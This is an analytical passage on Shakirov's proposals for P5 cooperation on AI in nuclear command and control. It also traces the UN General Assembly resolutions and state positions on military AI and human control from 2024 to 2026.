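Saltini agrees that experts have hardly discussed these connections. Her framework for scoring risk puts monitoring the health of systems in the lowest category and logistics in the next one up. That is reasonable for each use on its own, but it could miss harm that a minor system causes by affecting a major one. Shakirov's recommendation is a useful correction, and states could act on it without revealing anything, since each would begin by examining its own systems.

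The other concerns conventional weapons. Russian authors worry that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command infrastructure, and Shakirov wants states to analyse how destabilising this would be and what they could do about it. A country that fears losing its nuclear weapons to a conventional attack may decide to launch as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles, which leaves very little time to discover a false alarm. SIPRI (2025) adds that military AI can affect nuclear decisions even when nobody aims it at nuclear forces, because faster detection and response in a conventional crisis can push leaders to react sooner. This makes the recommendation hard to carry out in talks on nuclear command alone, especially as the drones that most worry one side may be central to the other's plans for conventional war.

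### Testing AI and using it for stability

Shakirov also recommends learning from fields where risk assessment and AI safety audits are more mature. States would survey how people in those fields establish confidence in a system, including whether they can see how it works and interpret its results. He expects this to open a general discussion of testing and of how far those lessons apply to nuclear decisions. He does not name the fields, but medicine is an obvious candidate, since hospitals also need to know when to trust a machine's reading of an image.

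The comparison is limited because a hospital can check software against thousands of patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, and nobody has a comparable record of nuclear attacks. Secrecy also rules out most independent auditors. The P5 could share testing methods more easily than results. Saltini goes further and proposes a joint laboratory where countries would test their AI applications for vulnerabilities together, though Russia and the United States seem unlikely to bring real nuclear systems to it.

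Shakirov's remaining proposal is that states explore how AI could increase stability and improve relations between them. He observes that the debate leans towards treating the technology as a threat to stability. Better analysis of warning data, for instance, could expose a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time. But a use of AI that benefits one state can frighten another. Saltini lists tracking submarines among AI's potential benefits, but submarines deter an attack largely because enemies cannot find them. A use of AI would be a good candidate for cooperation only if each state would be content for its rivals to have it too.

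### What the companion studies proposed

*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), by Su and Jingdong Yuan, combines Chinese-language research with official documents. One of its questions is how China and the rest of the P5 could reach a common understanding of a responsible command system. Saltini, who also wrote the British study, recommends steps the UK could take alone as well as measures for the P5.

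The European Leadership Network's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) makes the proposals closest to Shakirov's. It also recommends bringing technical specialists together with nuclear experts and calls for a P5 initiative on AI in nuclear command. But it suggests that the five states issue a statement on keeping humans in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in the decision, and set up strong channels for crisis communication. Saltini also wants a shared commitment to human control, and she proposes a moratorium on putting the riskiest models, including large language models, into the most sensitive parts of nuclear command until developers can fully interpret them and have solved their technical risks.

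Shakirov's list includes neither a moratorium nor a pledge of human control. The missing pledge is surprising because the Russian authors he surveyed widely support human control. He may have thought that a pledge would add little while states still disagreed about its terms, and that the glossary had to come first. Saltini found that all five states value human judgment in nuclear decisions but interpret "humans in the loop" differently, and that Russia is even less open than China about what the phrase means in practice.

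## Have states moved towards the cooperation he proposed?

States have discussed military AI much more since Shakirov's paper appeared in November 2023, but mostly in forums open to every UN member rather than among the P5, the group his paper addressed. The resolutions that came closest to his proposals passed despite Russia's opposition. There is no evidence that he influenced any of them. Some of his ideas, such as agreeing on terms first, are so common in arms control that diplomats could have reached them without him.

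### Military AI at the General Assembly

On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. It confirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, the laws of war and human rights law, applies to military uses of AI. Governments then sent the Secretary-General their views for a report. Russia opposed the resolution. According to Martirosyan, Russia argued that the text could undermine the Group of Governmental Experts, the consensus body on lethal autonomous weapons. It also objected to criteria for "responsible use" and to references to regional initiatives, which it did not want to become the standard for global talks.

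Sources give two different totals for the vote. Martirosyan reports 165 in favour, two against and six abstentions, but does not make clear whether this was in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, or in the later plenary. The Association of Reintegration of Crimea, a strongly partisan Ukrainian group, reports 159 to two and says Russia voted against. For a follow-up resolution in 2025, the association reports 167 to five, which matches the plenary count in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The committee count was 163 to five. The association probably used the plenary figure for 2024 too, so Martirosyan's total is most likely from the committee vote.

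According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States joined Russia in voting against the follow-up, resolution 80/58, as did Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The United States had supported the 2024 text, but Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it now feared a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". Russia's main complaints concerned the forum and the concepts, so the two countries voted the same way for different reasons.

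Resolution 80/58 led to a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, where governments and non-governmental organisations discussed military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The meeting somewhat resembles the regular exchanges Shakirov proposed, though he had in mind talks among the P5 about nuclear command. The Geneva mandate was for three days of informal talks among all UN members on military AI in general. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the meeting only had to produce a factual summary for the First Committee.

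### Russia's case against new forums

Russia explained its position in its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General and again in its June 2026 working paper for the Geneva talks. In both, it calls the Group of Governmental Experts the "optimal" place to discuss military AI. It argues that the group includes the main developers of these weapons, balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests and already looks beyond autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so Russia can block any decision it dislikes. Russia wants the group to continue under a new mandate after 2026.

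In its working paper, Russia rejects REAIM, the summits on responsible military AI outside the UN, as "destructive". In Russia's view, a small circle of mostly Western states writes standards there and then presents them to everyone else as finished. Russia also questions who would decide whether a state's use of AI is "responsible". At the REAIM summit in La Coruña in February 2026, 34 states signed a declaration, according to the Association of Reintegration of Crimea. The signatories of this non-binding declaration want people to remain accountable for the consequences of military AI and want developers to assess legal risks throughout a system's life, which somewhat resembles Shakirov's proposal on risk assessment and audits. Russia has a point about limited membership, since so few states signed.

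However, Russia also opposes a new working group open to every UN member. It says that the UN can't afford one during its cash crisis and that other bodies already cover the subject. Yet in 2018 Russia proposed such a group on cyber security. The money problem is real, but Russia more likely changed its position because it wanted to shape new rules for cyberspace and sees no need for new restrictions on weapons that use AI.

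Russia's position softened slightly between the two documents. In 2025 it warned against creating any additional forum. By June 2026 it did not object to a multilateral dialogue, provided that governments ran it and made decisions by consensus. It recommended holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all member states that makes recommendations, and listed definitions, transparency and confidence-building measures among the possible topics.

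The interest in definitions is the clearest overlap with Shakirov, whose first recommendation was a glossary. He thought shared terms would help governments understand each other, but Russia maintains that it is too early even to start discussing restrictions until states agree on a "basic language". Under that condition, any participant in a consensus forum could postpone those discussions indefinitely by refusing to agree on a definition.

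Russia's position on testing is close to the opposite of Shakirov's. He said states should learn to assess transparency and interpretability, among other things. Russia calls "reliability, explainability and traceability" subjective categories that have no place in the discussion. This is hard to reconcile with its own list of ways to keep weapons under human control, which begins with making them more reliable. The list also includes limits on targets, testing in realistic conditions and the ability to switch a weapon off. Russia insists that each state should choose its own methods from among these, and it rejects "meaningful human control" as a common standard.

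Most governments want to go further. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Six, including Russia and the United States, voted against it, and seven, including China, abstained. The resolution calls on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of an instrument under discussion in the Group of Governmental Experts, "with a view to future negotiations". It also calls for the talks to consider ethical and humanitarian concerns, which Russia does not accept as sufficient grounds for restrictions. The resolution's supporters are willing to use Russia's preferred forum, so the dispute is also about whether that forum should produce new rules.

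In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako tests Russia's argument about autonomous weapons against its conduct in Ukraine. Russia says that well-designed autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the laws of war, and that the ability to intervene is one way to keep them under control. Mako points to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, so the operator can abort an attack at any time. Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians. In 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, a 120 per cent increase in casualties from 2024.

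This is strong evidence that technical safeguards do not make an army obey the law. It is weaker evidence that a new standard of human control is needed, because an operator who deliberately aims at a civilian is already in full control. Such a standard would do more to prevent machine errors than deliberate crimes by operators.

### The resolution on nuclear command

The draft resolution that Shakirov described without comment in October 2025 became the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which kept the phrase he quoted. In it the Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and rule out systems that independently start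 a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also wants existing disarmament bodies to develop "common understandings" and confidence-building measures, and it put the subject on the agenda of its next session.

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The plenary vote on 1 December was 118 to nine, again with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

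Russia's delegate explained its vote on 30 October, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The delegate called the draft premature because states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so they could interpret any commitment differently. The delegate also said that AI in nuclear forces belonged in a wider discussion of strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants.

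Much of this resembles Shakirov's paper. He also saw the lack of a common language as a problem, addressed his proposals to nuclear-weapon states and wanted them to consider how conventional weapons with AI could threaten nuclear forces. But he was proposing work for those states to begin, while Russia's delegate gave reasons to vote no and suggested no talks in place of the resolution. The call for common understandings would have supported the work on definitions that Russia said was missing.

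France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States the next day. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), the three governments thought the resolution included too little about AI's possible benefits. They also repeated their commitment to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They voted against the resolution, although they say they already meet its main demand.

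The missing benefits don't fully explain those votes, since Japan and India made similar complaints and only abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore institute RSIS, suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This seems the better explanation, because a government may be happy to promise human control yet unwilling to let other states demand it or ask for reports on how it keeps the promise.

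China told the committee that the draft contained "commendable elements" but overemphasized risk and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command. It also abstained on the paragraph that placed the issue on the next session's agenda. Pakistan, which is outside the P5, abstained on the whole text but supported that paragraph. Its delegate thought the resolution was too narrow because fully autonomous weapons and AI tools that advise commanders could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. This view is close to Shakirov's recommendation on conventional weapons.

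Mexico, which led the work on the draft, argued that failing to act could lead to catastrophe. It also stressed that the resolution created no new process and cost nothing, which answers one of Russia's usual objections to new forums. Other supporters replied more sharply after the vote. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the nuclear-weapon states had "elected to turn their back" even though Mexico had weakened the text to seek agreement. It wanted an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence. Zimbabwe said computers should never be able to decide on a nuclear launch.

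The resolution's preamble also makes a rough start on Shakirov's "fear-mapping" by listing several fears, including shorter decision times, false outputs, intrusion by outsiders and an accidental nuclear launch. But he wanted the nuclear-weapon states to list their own fears and then work out how each danger could arise, and the resolution's sponsors have no nuclear weapons. Switzerland's objections show why the second step matters. It voted in favour, but complained that the paragraph on technical failures mixed general computer risks with AI-specific ones and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

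These texts also contain something similar to Shakirov's proposal to look for stabilising uses of AI. The Assembly mentions that AI could help verify nuclear disarmament, and Switzerland wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. His proposed rule against interference has made no comparable progress in these texts. The resolution names intrusion as a danger but does not call on states to refrain from attacking each other's nuclear AI. Russia's 2025 submission recommends protecting military AI against unauthorised access, but that is a task for the AI's owner and places no restriction on rivals.

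### The P5 and human control

It is unclear whether the P5 have discussed AI together since 2023. None of the five mentioned such talks when explaining its vote on the nuclear command resolution, though they could have held them privately. The resolution's preamble records two smaller agreements. On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and France and the United Kingdom have affirmed a similar policy. Russia is the only P5 member without a commitment in that list, although its military authors broadly reject letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, and its 2025 submission holds people responsible for decisions to use force.

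Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the US-China affirmation, according to RSIS. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The French and British policy also covers the actions critical to informing that decision. The Assembly urged other states to make similar declarations.

The US-China affirmation does not closely match anything on Shakirov's list, which did not include a pledge of human control. The French study published alongside his suggested that the P5 make such a pledge together. The wording the Assembly quotes does not define "human control", and Shakirov's glossary was meant to solve that kind of problem.
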